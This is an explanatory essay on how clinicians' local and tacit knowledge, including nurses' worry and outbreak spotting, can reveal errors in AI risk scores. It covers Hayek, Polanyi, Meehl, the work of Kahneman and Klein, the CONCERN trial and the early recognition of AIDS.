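# How Practitioners' Local and Tacit Knowledge Exposes AI Errors

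## What are local and tacit knowledge, and why might an AI system lack them?

Local knowledge is what a person knows about a particular place, population, time or workplace that does not hold everywhere. Tacit knowledge is what a person can use to make judgments but cannot fully put into words. Doctors, nurses, social workers and judges have both kinds, and many now work with AI systems that produce a risk score or a recommendation for each case. They can sometimes tell that an output is wrong because they know something the system never received as data or never learned to recognise.

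In a hypothetical case, a small rural clinic uses a triage model, a program that estimates each patient's risk of becoming seriously ill. Four patients come in one morning with mild stomach complaints. The model rates each of them low risk based on their age, temperature, pulse, symptoms and medical history, because few past patients with similar records became seriously ill. But the doctor has worked in the district for years and knows that all four drink from the same well. The clinic's form has no field for water supply, and the model scores each patient separately. The doctor therefore has reason to suspect contaminated water, which would put all four at greater risk than their scores suggest. She could be wrong, and the shared well is weaker evidence if many of the clinic's other patients also drink from it.

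The clinic has a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the system's output and can change it before it takes effect. If the doctor keeps the four patients for observation despite their low scores, she makes an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. If the scores were wrong, it is a corrective override. She might instead send all four home because their scores are low, even though she knows about the well. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or its lack of a warning, despite available evidence against it. The arrangement is meant to achieve complementarity, in which a person and a model together make better decisions than either would alone.

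In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) argues that experts who check automated outputs need deep domain knowledge and tacit understanding, like the doctor's, to notice "contextually inappropriate recommendations" and subtle flaws in outputs that look coherent. His paper is conceptual and does not establish how often experts notice such errors.

### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek (1945) gave the classic description of local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument about economic planning. He objected that economists treated scientific knowledge, the knowledge of general rules, as if it were the only kind, when people also have "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are a shipper who makes a living from the half-filled journeys of tramp steamers, and someone who knows of an idle machine or a surplus stock that could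 cover an interruption in supplies. Anyone who knows such a thing could say it in a sentence, but getting it to a distant authority in time and in a usable form is difficult.

In Hayek's view, statistics do not solve this because statisticians produce them by leaving out differences. They group items that differ in location, quality and other respects as one kind of resource, and the differences they drop may be the ones that matter for a specific decision. The clinic's form does the same to the four patients. It records a mild stomach complaint and a normal pulse for each, as it could for a patient from any other village.

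Hayek's claim that this sort of knowledge cannot, by its nature, enter into statistics is too strong for an AI system. The clinic could add a field for water supply, and a system that reads free-text notes would receive the fact if the doctor had typed it. But the designers cannot list in advance every local circumstance that will matter, since this month it is a well and next month it may be a batch of spoiled food. Hayek did stress change, arguing that economic problems arise only because circumstances do not stay as people expected.

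He also thought that the "man on the spot" knows his immediate surroundings intimately but still needs information from beyond them. The doctor, for example, may not know that clinics across the region are seeing the same complaint in people who have never used the well she suspects, which would be good evidence that the well is not the cause.

### Knowledge that resists words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the standard account of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that we know things we cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she does it. Polanyi explained this by two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to riding as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them. If she shifted her full attention to those acts, she could no longer ride properly.

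He thought recognition works the same way. People pick out a familiar face at a glance, though almost any description they could give would fit millions of others. The British police of his day had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics, and even then the picture was only one clue among several. He also used the example of medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he considered that knowledge useless until the student had learned to apply it at the bedside, and he expected a doctor's diagnostic ability to keep developing with practice.

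People can be aware of using tacit knowledge and still be unable to explain it. Polanyi pointed out that a skier racing down a slope is intensely aware of controlling his body, yet could not state the principles by which he stays upright. In other cases the awareness is fainter. Polanyi described an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. If experts are at all like these subjects, a practitioner can be right to be alarmed and still give a mistaken reason. This makes it hard for others to decide whether to believe her, because many unsound alarms also come with bad reasons.

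People can make tacit knowledge partly explicit. Motion studies, for example, identify some of the movements that make up a skill. Polanyi accepted that these studies help in training, though he thought they were always incomplete. Elicitation, meaning any method for getting experts to reveal the cues and reasoning behind their judgments, depends on experts being able to express some of what they know.

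Local and tacit knowledge overlap but are not the same. The doctor's knowledge of the well is local, and she can state it in one sentence. A physician who taps a patient's chest and judges what lies beneath from the sound and feel is using a tacit skill that works equally well in other countries. Some knowledge is both local and tacit. For example, a nurse who has looked after the same man for years may see that he is not himself today but be unable to list the signs. A colleague can check a stated fact or type it into a record, but a tacit impression is available only while the person who has it is there to look.

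A machine can learn some things that people cannot put into words. A model trained on enough labelled photographs, for example, can learn to recognise a pattern that nobody described to it. But the pattern has to be present in its input. The clinic's model takes in a table of vital signs and history, which does not show how the patient looks.

### Recorded and unrecorded information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, put the situation into a simple model. Let Y be the outcome that everyone wants to predict, such as how ill a patient becomes. Let X stand for the recorded features, and U for unrecorded information, meaning facts relevant to the outcome that the practitioner can observe and the model's inputs do not contain. In the simplest version

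Y = X + U + ε

where ε is noise that nobody can predict, and X, U and ε are independent of one another and average zero. The system receives only X, so its best possible estimate of Y is X. It will miss by U + ε, and neither more training cases nor a cleverer algorithm can shrink that error, because X carries no trace of U. In the clinic, U includes the well.

The practitioner can observe both X and U. Observing U helps only if U affects the outcome and she picks up on that effect. Her judgment is also noisy. As an example, Alur and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan (2018), who found that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. The judges were responding to something outside the case file that had no bearing on the case.

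A practitioner can have valuable information and still predict worse than the system. Alur and colleagues imagine an expert who uses a crude rule of thumb, counting X and U each as plus one if positive and minus one if negative. As an invented example, suppose that X is always 3 or −3, U is always 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and there is no noise.

| X | U | Outcome Y | System's estimate | Expert's estimate |
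|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 |

The system is off by 1 every time and the expert by 2, so the expert's average squared error is four times as large (4 against 1). Doubling all her estimates, which is the best that any multiplier can do, still leaves an average squared error of 2. Yet someone with both sets of estimates could work out every outcome exactly, because the expert's estimates contain the information that the system lacks. When the system's estimate is 3, an expert estimate of 2 means that U is 1, and an expert estimate of 0 means that U is −1. Comparing the accuracy of a doctor and a model therefore cannot show whether the doctor has anything to add, and researchers need statistical tests designed for that question.

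The model also helps distinguish tacit skill from missing facts. A radiologist who reads a scan better than a particular program does, from the same image, has a skill that a better program might acquire. A doctor who knows about the well has U, which no program confined to the four records can get.

### Four ways to know that an output is wrong

Practitioners can come to know that an output is wrong by at least four routes, each of which could arise in the same clinic.

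1. A decisive fact is missing from the inputs. A patient tells the doctor that he stopped taking his heart tablets a week ago, and the form has no place for it.
2. An input is false. The record gives a patient's weight as 48 kilograms, and the nurse is looking at a man of about twice that.
3. Local conditions have changed since training. The model learned from years in which patients sent home could collect medicine in the village, and the only pharmacy closed last month.
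4. The cases mean something only when taken together. Four mild stomach complaints are unremarkable one by one, and four from the same well on the same morning may not be.

These routes need different fixes. The nurse can correct the weight and run the model again. The closed pharmacy is an example of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can affect every patient who needs medicine, so correcting one rating does little. The well is the hardest problem to fix. Adding a field for water supply would record each patient's well, but a model that scores patients one at a time would still have no information that three other people from that well were ill.

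### Broken legs

The best-known example of a decisive missing fact is the broken leg, which the American psychologist Paul Meehl discussed in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts very well whether a certain man will go to the cinema in a given week, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the formula's prediction for that week. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are rare, and the past weeks used to build it may not include one.

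Meehl accepted the exception but warned that people who are free to override a formula see such exceptions far too often. A broken leg is a good exception because anyone can verify it and it will almost certainly stop the man from going out. Neither is true of a feeling that he seems rather tired this week. As a made-up example, suppose the formula is right in 90 weeks out of 100, and a person overrides it in eleven of them, once for a real broken leg and ten times on hunches that carry no information. The broken leg override corrects one prediction. About one of the hunches will happen to correct a wrong prediction, and about nine will spoil a right one. The number of correct predictions falls from 90 to about 83, even though the person was right about the leg.

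Having extra information does not guarantee using it well. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gathered 136 studies in which human judges and a mechanical procedure, such as an equation or a table, predicted the same outcomes, including diagnoses, parole violations and success in training. They counted a gap as decisive if it was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the mechanical procedure, 8 favoured the people and 64 were roughly equal. In most of the studies the people had all the information the procedure had and more, and the procedure never had more than the people.

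One of their examples is a 1943 study by Sarbin that compared counsellors with an equation at predicting the grades of college freshmen. The equation used two numbers, the student's aptitude test score and high school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with other test results, an eight-page form about the student's home and habits, a preliminary interviewer's notes, and their own interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades significantly worse.

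The interviews may still have been useful. Grove and Meehl thought the additional data were probably one reason why clinicians matched the formulas in 64 studies, and the table above shows how someone can be less accurate than a formula and still know something useful. They also compared people with formulas, whereas the doctor in the clinic sees the model's rating first and then decides whether to depart from it. The judges' experience made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula, which is harder to reconcile with Polanyi's expectation that diagnostic ability would keep growing with practice. Perhaps practice improves people's ability to recognize particular signs more than their ability to weigh many signs in making a forecast.

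## How do experienced practitioners sense that something is wrong before they can say why?

Experience barely helped the judges in Grove and Meehl's studies, yet some experienced people notice trouble early and are right. The psychologist Gary Klein began studying such people in the 1980s, starting with firefighting commanders. Commanders at a fire have no time to list and compare options, and Klein and his colleagues wanted to know how commanders still made good decisions. Most commanders considered only one option, rather than the two the researchers had guessed they would consider, and they usually needed no other.

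### Recognition and unease

Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. He restated it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), which he wrote with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career showing where intuition fails. They describe how a fire commander spends more than ten years building up a store of patterns from fires he has fought and others he has imagined or discussed. At a new fire, some cues match one of these patterns, which brings a plausible action to mind. He imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work here. If it would, he goes ahead, and if he finds a flaw, he adjusts it. He considers the next most plausible action only if he cannot easily fix the first.

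The match also gives him expectations, such as how the flames are likely to spread through the building, so he can notice when the fire does something else. Kahneman and Klein attribute experts' ability to spot anomalies to their sense of what is typical and familiar. A departure from it can make an expert uneasy before he has worked out why.

Suppose a surgical nurse has cared for several hundred people recovering from the same bowel operation. By the second day, most of them are sitting up and asking when they can go home. One man has normal temperature, pulse and blood pressure, but he is quiet, has left his breakfast and keeps shifting about. He doesn't look the way she expects a recovering patient to look, though she may be unable to say which detail bothered her. If a model has rated him low risk from his vital signs, she has some reason to doubt the rating.

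Kahneman and Klein both accept a definition by Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters and concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue gives the expert access to information in memory, which supplies the answer. Simon and a colleague estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. The nurse would then sense that something is wrong in the same way a child recognises a dog, without being able to list the cues.

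This account goes further than Polanyi's, because it implies that a sound hunch depends on cues that somebody could in principle identify. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive. At first they could not say how, but interviewers later traced their judgments to specific signs, some missing from the medical literature.

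Confidence is a poor guide to whether a hunch is sound. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he felt convinced that he knew how the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but his conviction persisted. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is thin and repetitive. An expert may therefore be good at noticing that a patient does not fit a pattern but bad at telling whether a particular hunch came from that skill.

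### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they agreed on two conditions for it. First, the environment must offer valid cues, meaning things a person can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

A building about to collapse probably gives early signs, and so does a baby with an infection. Public information about a company probably does not reveal how its shares will perform, because the price would already reflect anything useful. Stock picking therefore fails the first condition, and so does long-range political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts for about fifteen years and found their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper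 readers. The condition does not require certainty, though. Poker players can develop skill because good bets pay off more often than bad ones, even if any single bet may lose.

People can also work in a regular environment without having had the chance to learn its patterns. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The steel responds to fire in a regular way, but the crew has never had the chance to learn how. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had an intuition that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and took each new case as proof that his intuition was right.

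In 1992, James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on expertise in different occupations. Livestock judges, test pilots, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and court judges did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at only some of their tasks. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal in most professions. An auditor, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and poor at sensing fraud. Neither the professional nor an onlooker can easily tell where the skill stops, so a person's job title is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular hunch.

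These conditions help explain why people did so poorly in Grove and Meehl's comparisons. Kahneman and Klein point out that most of those tasks were noisy and offered only weak cues to the outcome. A formula is better than people at finding weak cues and applies them more consistently. People usually learn strong, simple cues if they get enough practice, but practitioners who leave the judging to a system may stop getting that practice. Useful objections to a model's output are therefore likely to come mostly from people who see many cases through to the end and soon find out what happened. A nurse who is back on the ward the next morning is in a better position than a judge who sets bail on a forecast of what a defendant will do months later.

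### What makes nurses worry

Nurses' worry about patients is a good test of these ideas, partly because nurses in many hospitals can compare their own judgment with an early warning score. The score turns a patient's vital signs into points, and staff must act when the total is high. The National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians developed in Britain, uses blood pressure, heart rate, temperature, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, level of consciousness and whether the patient is on extra oxygen. It is far simpler than a machine learning model, but a nurse who is worried about a low-scoring patient still has to choose between the score and her own judgment. Some hospitals let her call a rapid response team, clinicians who specialise in patients who are getting worse, based on her worry alone.

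Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of adults on general wards to find out what lies behind such worry. They collected 170 descriptions, merged those that meant the same thing into 37 signs, and sorted the signs into ten indicators:

- changes in breathing
- changes in circulation, such as pale or clammy skin
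- fever, shivering or low temperature
- confusion, drowsiness or other changes in mental state
- agitation
- new or increasing pain
- a recovery that is not going as expected
- the patient's own report of feeling unwell
- the nurse's impression that the patient does not look right
- knowing that something is wrong without being able to give a reason

Many of the descriptions fit the idea of a violated expectation. Nurses spoke of patients who were not following the usual recovery pattern, were breathing only slightly faster than the day before, or were ringing the buzzer more often. Eleven of the 18 studies, all based on nurses' own accounts of their work, described nurses who knew that something was wrong but could not explain why. Five other studies analysed worry-based calls to rapid response teams, and neither gut feeling nor the nurse's impression of the patient appeared among the reasons.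 Nurses may look for a reason that the person answering will accept, or the forms may have had no place to record a feeling.

Seven of the 18 studies reported worry before the vital signs worsened. Worry can therefore come first, but this does not show how often it is right. Almost all the research was retrospective, and a nurse is likely to remember a worry that came true better than the many that came to nothing. The same weakness affects an older study that found doctors or nurses had expressed concern more often about patients who later had a cardiac arrest than about comparison patients.

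Ten years later, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, carried out a concept analysis, which defines a term by examining how researchers have used it. From 22 articles they concluded that worry has four parts. The nurse assesses the patient by measuring vital signs and by looking, touching and listening. She senses that something is off. She recognises that the patient is departing from the expected course. Finally, she processes all this in light of her experience, often by asking a colleague. They describe worry as a mixture of deliberate reasoning and intuition, whereas much of the earlier nursing literature had defined it as judgment without a rationale.

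They also put more weight than Klein's model does on knowing the individual patient. A nurse can infer little from a stranger's sombre mood, but the same mood may be alarming in a man who is usually boisterous. A nurse can learn what is normal for him only by spending time with him, so even a highly skilled agency nurse would lack this local knowledge on her first shift. Byrne and colleagues did not formally appraise the quality of the articles they drew on, however, and some may not have been empirical. Their scheme helps to define worry, but testing how accurate nurses' worry is would take a different kind of study.

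### How often worry is right

To measure how accurate nurses' worry is, researchers need nurses to record it before anyone knows the outcome. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, had nurses do this on two medical and two surgical units of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which had about 100 beds in total. They developed the Worry Factor, a score from 0 to 4, in focus groups with about 150 staff. A nurse gives 0 or 1 if she does not think the patient is actively deteriorating, and 2, 3 or 4 as her worry grows.

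Nurses scored their worry about every patient at the start of each shift, which usually lasted eight hours, and again whenever it changed. The scores did not go into the medical record. The researchers received 93 per cent of the expected forms, covering 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift). The table shows the scores at the start of shifts, how often worry rose to each level during a shift, and what happened next. The clinicians were usually physician assistants, nurse practitioners or junior doctors.

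| Worry score | Scores at start of shift | Rises during a shift | Nurse called a clinician | Clinician came to the bedside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23,252 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 6,639 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 613 | 1,025 | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 70 | 313 | 97% | 38% |
| 4 | 12 | 92 | 98% | 43% |

Serious worry was rare. Only about 2 per cent of the scores at the start of a shift were 2 or higher. Serious outcomes were rarer still, with 169 in total: 86 calls to the rapid response team, 76 transfers to intensive care and 7 emergency calls for resuscitation.

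On an average day, a patient had a 0.15 per cent chance of needing a transfer to intensive care. The risk rose to 2.6 per cent after a worry score of 3 or 4, and to 5.8 per cent after a 4. Romero-Brufau and colleagues also calculated likelihood ratios, which compare how common a score was before a transfer with how common it was otherwise. The ratio was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a 4 alone. (Their discussion assigns the 40.4 to scores of 3 or more, but the results give it for 4.)

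The score's accuracy, measured as the area under the curve, was 0.92 or 0.96, depending on how the scores were grouped. This is the chance that a nurse was more worried about a randomly chosen patient who then went to intensive care than about one who did not, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score would get 0.5.

A score can do this well and still produce mostly false alarms when the outcome is rare. Out of 1,000 patient-days with a worry score of 3 or 4, about 26 would be followed by a transfer within 24 hours. Even after a score of 4, about 94 patients in 100 would not be transferred the next day.

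Transfer is an incomplete measure, however, because staff can often treat a deteriorating patient on the ward. The researchers therefore examined all 492 episodes in which a nurse had scored a patient 3 or 4, or had scored one 2 and asked a clinician to come. Three reviewers read the records of each episode without knowing the score. In 380 episodes, or 77 per cent, at least two of them judged that the patient had been deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's bedside assessment. The other 112 were false alarms by that standard. Reviewers confirmed 68 per cent of the alarms from nurses with less than a year's experience and 79 per cent of those from other nurses. This modest difference is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's second condition.

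The 77 per cent figure is limited because reviewers looked only at patients whom a nurse had flagged. A patient who deteriorated without worrying the nurse, and recovered without a transfer or an emergency call, was not counted, so the study cannot show what share of all deteriorations nurses notice. A nurse's worry can also bring about the outcome it is used to predict. Within a day, 63 per cent of scores of 4 were followed by a call to the rapid response team, but nurses' worry is the most common reason for such calls. Transfers to intensive care are a better test, although a worried nurse who phones a doctor may prompt one. All the data came from a single hospital that hired its nurses selectively.

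Nurses nearly always called clinicians when the score rose to its highest level, but clinicians came to the bedside fewer than half the time. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* (Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar difficulty from focus groups with 45 Danish nurses in six hospitals. When a nurse rang a doctor about an unstable patient, the doctor would ask for the early warning score, and a score of 2 made the nurse's concern sound less serious than a 6 would have. Byrne and colleagues found that nurses who expect others to dismiss their worry may wait and watch instead of raising it. Some of what nurses notice is therefore never used to challenge a score.

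### Turning worry into a scale

One response is to express worry as a number, like the vital signs. Filip Haegdorens and colleagues did this in 2023 with the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale. Its nine items cover what a nurse can see or hear without instruments, including how well the patient speaks, how he says he feels, his facial expression, consciousness, behaviour, skin colour, responsiveness and gaze. The nurse scores each item 0 if the sign is absent, 1 if it is present and 2 if it is very present, for a total between 0 and 18. A patient who scores 5 or more is considered at high risk and needs an immediate response.

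A patient with a fixed gaze (2 points), slow responses (2) and slightly grey skin (1) would just reach the threshold. Because no item can contribute more than 2 points, a nurse must see at least three signs before the scale triggers an alarm. This guards against overreacting to one odd detail, but it also prevents a single striking sign from triggering an alarm.

In *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary on the scale, Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024) report its developers' claim that it outperformed the National Early Warning Score. Zhao and colleagues object that the scale does not define the difference between "present" and "very present", so two nurses may score the same patient differently. Changes in skin colour are harder to see on dark skin, and some patients cannot say how they feel. The developers also collected their data in just one hospital. In *Validation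 and Psychometric Evaluation of the Persian Version of the Nurse Intuition* (2026), researchers kept the scale's threshold of 5 for their translation but called it provisional because they had not collected the patient outcomes needed to test it.

Danish hospitals have tried a simpler arrangement. The Individual Early Warning Score starts from the same vital signs as the national score but lets nursing staff subtract up to 4 points or add up to 6 based on their own assessment. Nurses told Langkjaer and colleagues that an adjustment was an easy way to pass on a concern to the next shift. Some still felt that changing the score departed from protocol and feared making a mistake. They also said it was difficult to adjust the score for a patient they did not know.

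### Does worry only restate the vital signs?

Nurses measure vital signs themselves, so their worry might mostly reflect those measurements. Langkjaer and colleagues cite a finding that 84 per cent of patients have abnormal vital signs before a serious event such as a cardiac arrest. If nurses were only reacting to those signs, their worry could predict deterioration very well without adding information to a model that already uses them.

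The Mayo study cannot rule this out, because Romero-Brufau and colleagues did not adjust for vital signs. They argued that nurses' worry must reflect more than vital signs, since it predicted transfers better than most published early warning scores had. But those scores were tested on other patients in other hospitals, and nurses might also beat them just by weighing the same vital signs more sensibly. The comparison between the intuition scale and the National Early Warning Score has a similar problem, because nurses may have seen the vital signs before filling in the scale.

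The most direct evidence comes from a Dutch study of surgical patients. Douw and colleagues turned nine of their ten indicators into the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score and followed patients forward in time. According to Romero-Brufau and colleagues, the study concluded that adding the worry score improved on criteria that used vital signs alone. The score therefore added information beyond the vital signs, at least on surgical wards. That information may not all have come from intuition, because the nine indicators include breathing, circulation and shivering, which overlap with what the vital signs measure.

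The earlier review by Douw and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether nurses' worry depends on vital signs. In seven studies, nurses worried before the vital signs worsened, and some of the things that worried them, such as pain, agitation and a stalled recovery, are not vital signs. But many of the studies in which nurses mentioned vital signs described worry about minor changes in them. A slight rise in breathing rate since yesterday may add no points to a score with fixed cut-offs, but it is in the chart, and a model that tracked each patient's trend could learn to use it, though it would still miss cues the chart doesn't record, such as a look in the patient's eyes.

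Nurses' worry probably adds some information beyond the vital signs, but the direct evidence is narrow, and how much it adds is uncertain. A convincing test would compare patients with nearly identical vital signs and see whether those whose nurses were worried got worse more often.

### A model that learns from nurses' concern

A worried nurse also checks on her patient more often and writes more in the record, including optional comments that colleagues rarely read. On a paper chart she could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, electronic records lack visual signals that stand out in the same way.

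The CONCERN early warning system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) uses this behaviour as data. It analyses patterns in nurses' written notes and in how they chart, such as when and how often they assess a patient. In the terms of Alur and colleagues' model, the nurse observes the unrecorded information U, and her charting leaves a trace of it in the recorded features X. The system still has no access to the patient's pallor, but it may have a record that his nurse took an unscheduled blood pressure reading at three in the morning.

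*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on records from 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019. It uses the past 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. Deterioration means a cardiac arrest, a rapid response call, sepsis, a transfer to intensive care or death. The model uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. Every hour the system updates a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name on the list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. In earlier work, the team reported that CONCERN could predict deterioration 42 hours sooner than other leading systems.

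The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems in the northeastern United States, between October 2020 and October 2022. The researchers randomly split 74 hospital units, including intensive care units, into 37 where staff saw the icon and 37 where staff carried on as usual. They excluded specialty wards such as oncology, and patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

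After adjustment for age, other illnesses and several other factors, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6 per cent lower in the CONCERN group (hazard ratio 0.644, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). There were 181 deaths in that group and 265 under usual care, or roughly 5 and 10 per 1,000 stays before adjustment. The risk of sepsis was 7.5 per cent lower. Hospital stays were 11.2 per cent shorter according to the abstract, although the adjusted ratio printed beside that figure, 0.914, corresponds to about 9 per cent. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 per cent.

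The system may help partly by prompting more transfers, if staff move patients while treatment can still save them. Those transfers also take up beds. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial favorably for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, advised hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system.

The rise in transfers also complicates the result for deaths. Rossetti and colleagues describe a method that stops counting at each patient's first serious event. If a patient moves to intensive care unexpectedly and dies there a week later, the main analysis records a transfer and no death. Since the CONCERN group had more transfers, this rule could have lowered its count of deaths even if the system had saved nobody. The rule may explain only a small part of a gap of this size, but a comparison of all deaths in hospital, including those that followed another serious event, would be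 easier to interpret.

Many patients also moved between units with and without the icon, so the researchers had to assign each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Because the usual-care units had no such icon, the researchers cannot separate the value of nurses' concern from the value of a visible prompt that makes a whole team look again at a patient. To do that, they would need a comparison group with a similar icon driven by vital signs.

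The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Sarah Rossetti said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" that nurses put into the record. This dependence becomes a weakness when a ward is so short of staff that worried nurses have no time for extra checks. Their charting will then look like that of unworried nurses, and the model may rate their patients as safer than they are.

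## How do practitioners spot unusual groups of cases, and when are they fooled?

A worried nurse compares one patient with what she expects of him. A rural doctor might notice that four of her patients drink from the same well. She has little reason to worry about any one of them, but their number and what they have in common make her suspicious. Health workers have discovered new diseases by noticing groups like this, but similar groups also occur by chance, and people often mistake them for outbreaks.

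### Why single scores and national totals miss a local cluster

The clinic's triage model scores each patient separately, so a man gets the same rating whether he is the first or the fourth with his symptoms that morning. To change this, the designers would have to decide which symptoms count as similar and how near and how recent the cases must be, then give the model the number of matching cases.

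Health authorities usually count cases for a whole region or country, and a cluster at one clinic can go unnoticed in the total. Suppose the doctor's four patients share a particular set of symptoms, and a clinic like hers sees an average of 0.5 such cases a month. A country with 1,000 of these clinics would expect 500 cases a month. If the cases are independent, chance alone will make that total vary with a standard deviation of about 22, the square root of 500. Four cases in one clinic are 3.5 more than expected, which is about 0.16 standard deviations of the national total and too small an increase for anyone watching that total to notice.

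*Automated, Laboratory-based System Using the Internet for Disease Outbreak Detection, the Netherlands* (Widdowson, Bosman and colleagues, 2003) describes a national system that began issuing warnings in January 2002. Every day it adds up the laboratory diagnoses of each germ over the past week and the past four weeks. For most germs, it raises a signal if either total is more than 2.56 standard deviations above the number predicted from earlier years. By that rule, the country in the example would need about 57 extra cases, so about seventeen clinics would need to have a bad well in the same month. Widdowson and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster of a common germ such as *Campylobacter* will probably be smaller than the normal variation in the national data. They suggest running the same check on data from groups of regional laboratories.

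National counts are better for finding outbreaks spread thinly over many places, where each doctor may see only one case. According to Widdowson and colleagues, this kind of automated check revealed every national salmonella outbreak detected in the Netherlands after 1998. In March 2002 the new system also signalled a rise in syphilis, which investigators traced to an outbreak that had begun in a large Dutch city the year before.

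### The first reports of AIDS

In 1981, several people in the United States noticed AIDS before any surveillance system was counting it. Neither this episode nor the Dutch outbreak of Legionnaires' disease described below involved AI. In both cases, disease surveillance had gaps that an AI system relying on the same records could also have.

Sandy Ford handled doctors' requests to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency, for drugs that were otherwise unavailable in the country. One was pentamidine, a treatment for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection found almost exclusively in people with severely weakened immune systems. *In Memoriam* (Schultz and Bloch, 2016), an obituary of Ford by two retired public health officials, describes the usual patients as children with immune deficiencies and adults taking drugs that suppress immunity. In early 1981 requests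 increased, and the new patients were men. A doctor in New York asked for a second course because the first had not worked, which had never happened before. Two weeks later, another New York doctor told her about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer. Ford learned that all these patients were gay, and she told her supervisor that something unusual was going on.

She had no formal training in medical science, but she had dealt with hundreds of doctors and knew what a typical request looked like. This fits Klein's account of how people detect anomalies, except that she was judging a stream of requests and had never met the patients.

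Meanwhile, doctors in Los Angeles had noticed the same disease in their patients. CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981) describes five men aged 29 to 36 whom three hospitals had treated for the infection between October 1980 and May 1981. Two had died. All five were gay, they did not know one another, and none had an apparent immune disorder that would explain the infection. The report suggested that some common exposure might have damaged their immune systems. It noted that all five had cytomegalovirus, a common virus, and had used inhalant drugs, but it reached no conclusion about the cause. The doctors had correctly linked the cases about two years before researchers published the first reports identifying HIV, the virus responsible.

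Official surveillance had no category for the new disease. According to a CDC history, the agency did not form a team to write a case definition until June 1981. CDC's task force on the outbreak formally asked state health departments for reports in early August, according to its paper *Epidemiologic Aspects of the Current Outbreak of Kaposi's Sarcoma and Opportunistic Infections* (1982). But CDC already had some of the evidence on file. It had been the country's only supplier of pentamidine since 1967 and routinely recorded patients' underlying conditions. The task force later reviewed these records back to 1976. A simple program could have counted requests for patients with no known immune disorder if someone had thought to ask for that count, but Ford noticed the change without anyone telling her what to look for.

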